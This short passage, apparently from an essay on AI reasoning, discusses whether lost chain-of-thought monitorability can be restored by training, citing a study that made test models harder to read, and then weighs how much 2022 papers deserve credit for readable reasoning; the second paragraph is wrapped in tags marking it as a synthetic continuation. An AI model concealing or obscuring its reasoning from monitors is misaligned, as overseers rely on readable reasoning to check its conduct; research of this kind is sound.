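The loss may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model for chains of thought that carry information about its final output. This improved monitorability in all three test models, which they had deliberately made harder to read for the experiment. It is unknown whether the method would work on something like Astra.

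Readable reasoning is a benefit of how AI developed, but the 2022 papers deserve credit for it only to the extent that they changed that development. If they made reasoning models arrive two months earlier, readable reasoning and the added capability both came two months earlier. The papers would deserve more credit if they had steered developers away from a less readable way of making models reason. But nearly all of the developers' models in 2022 were transformers of fixed depth, so developers would probably have ended up using written steps anyway.
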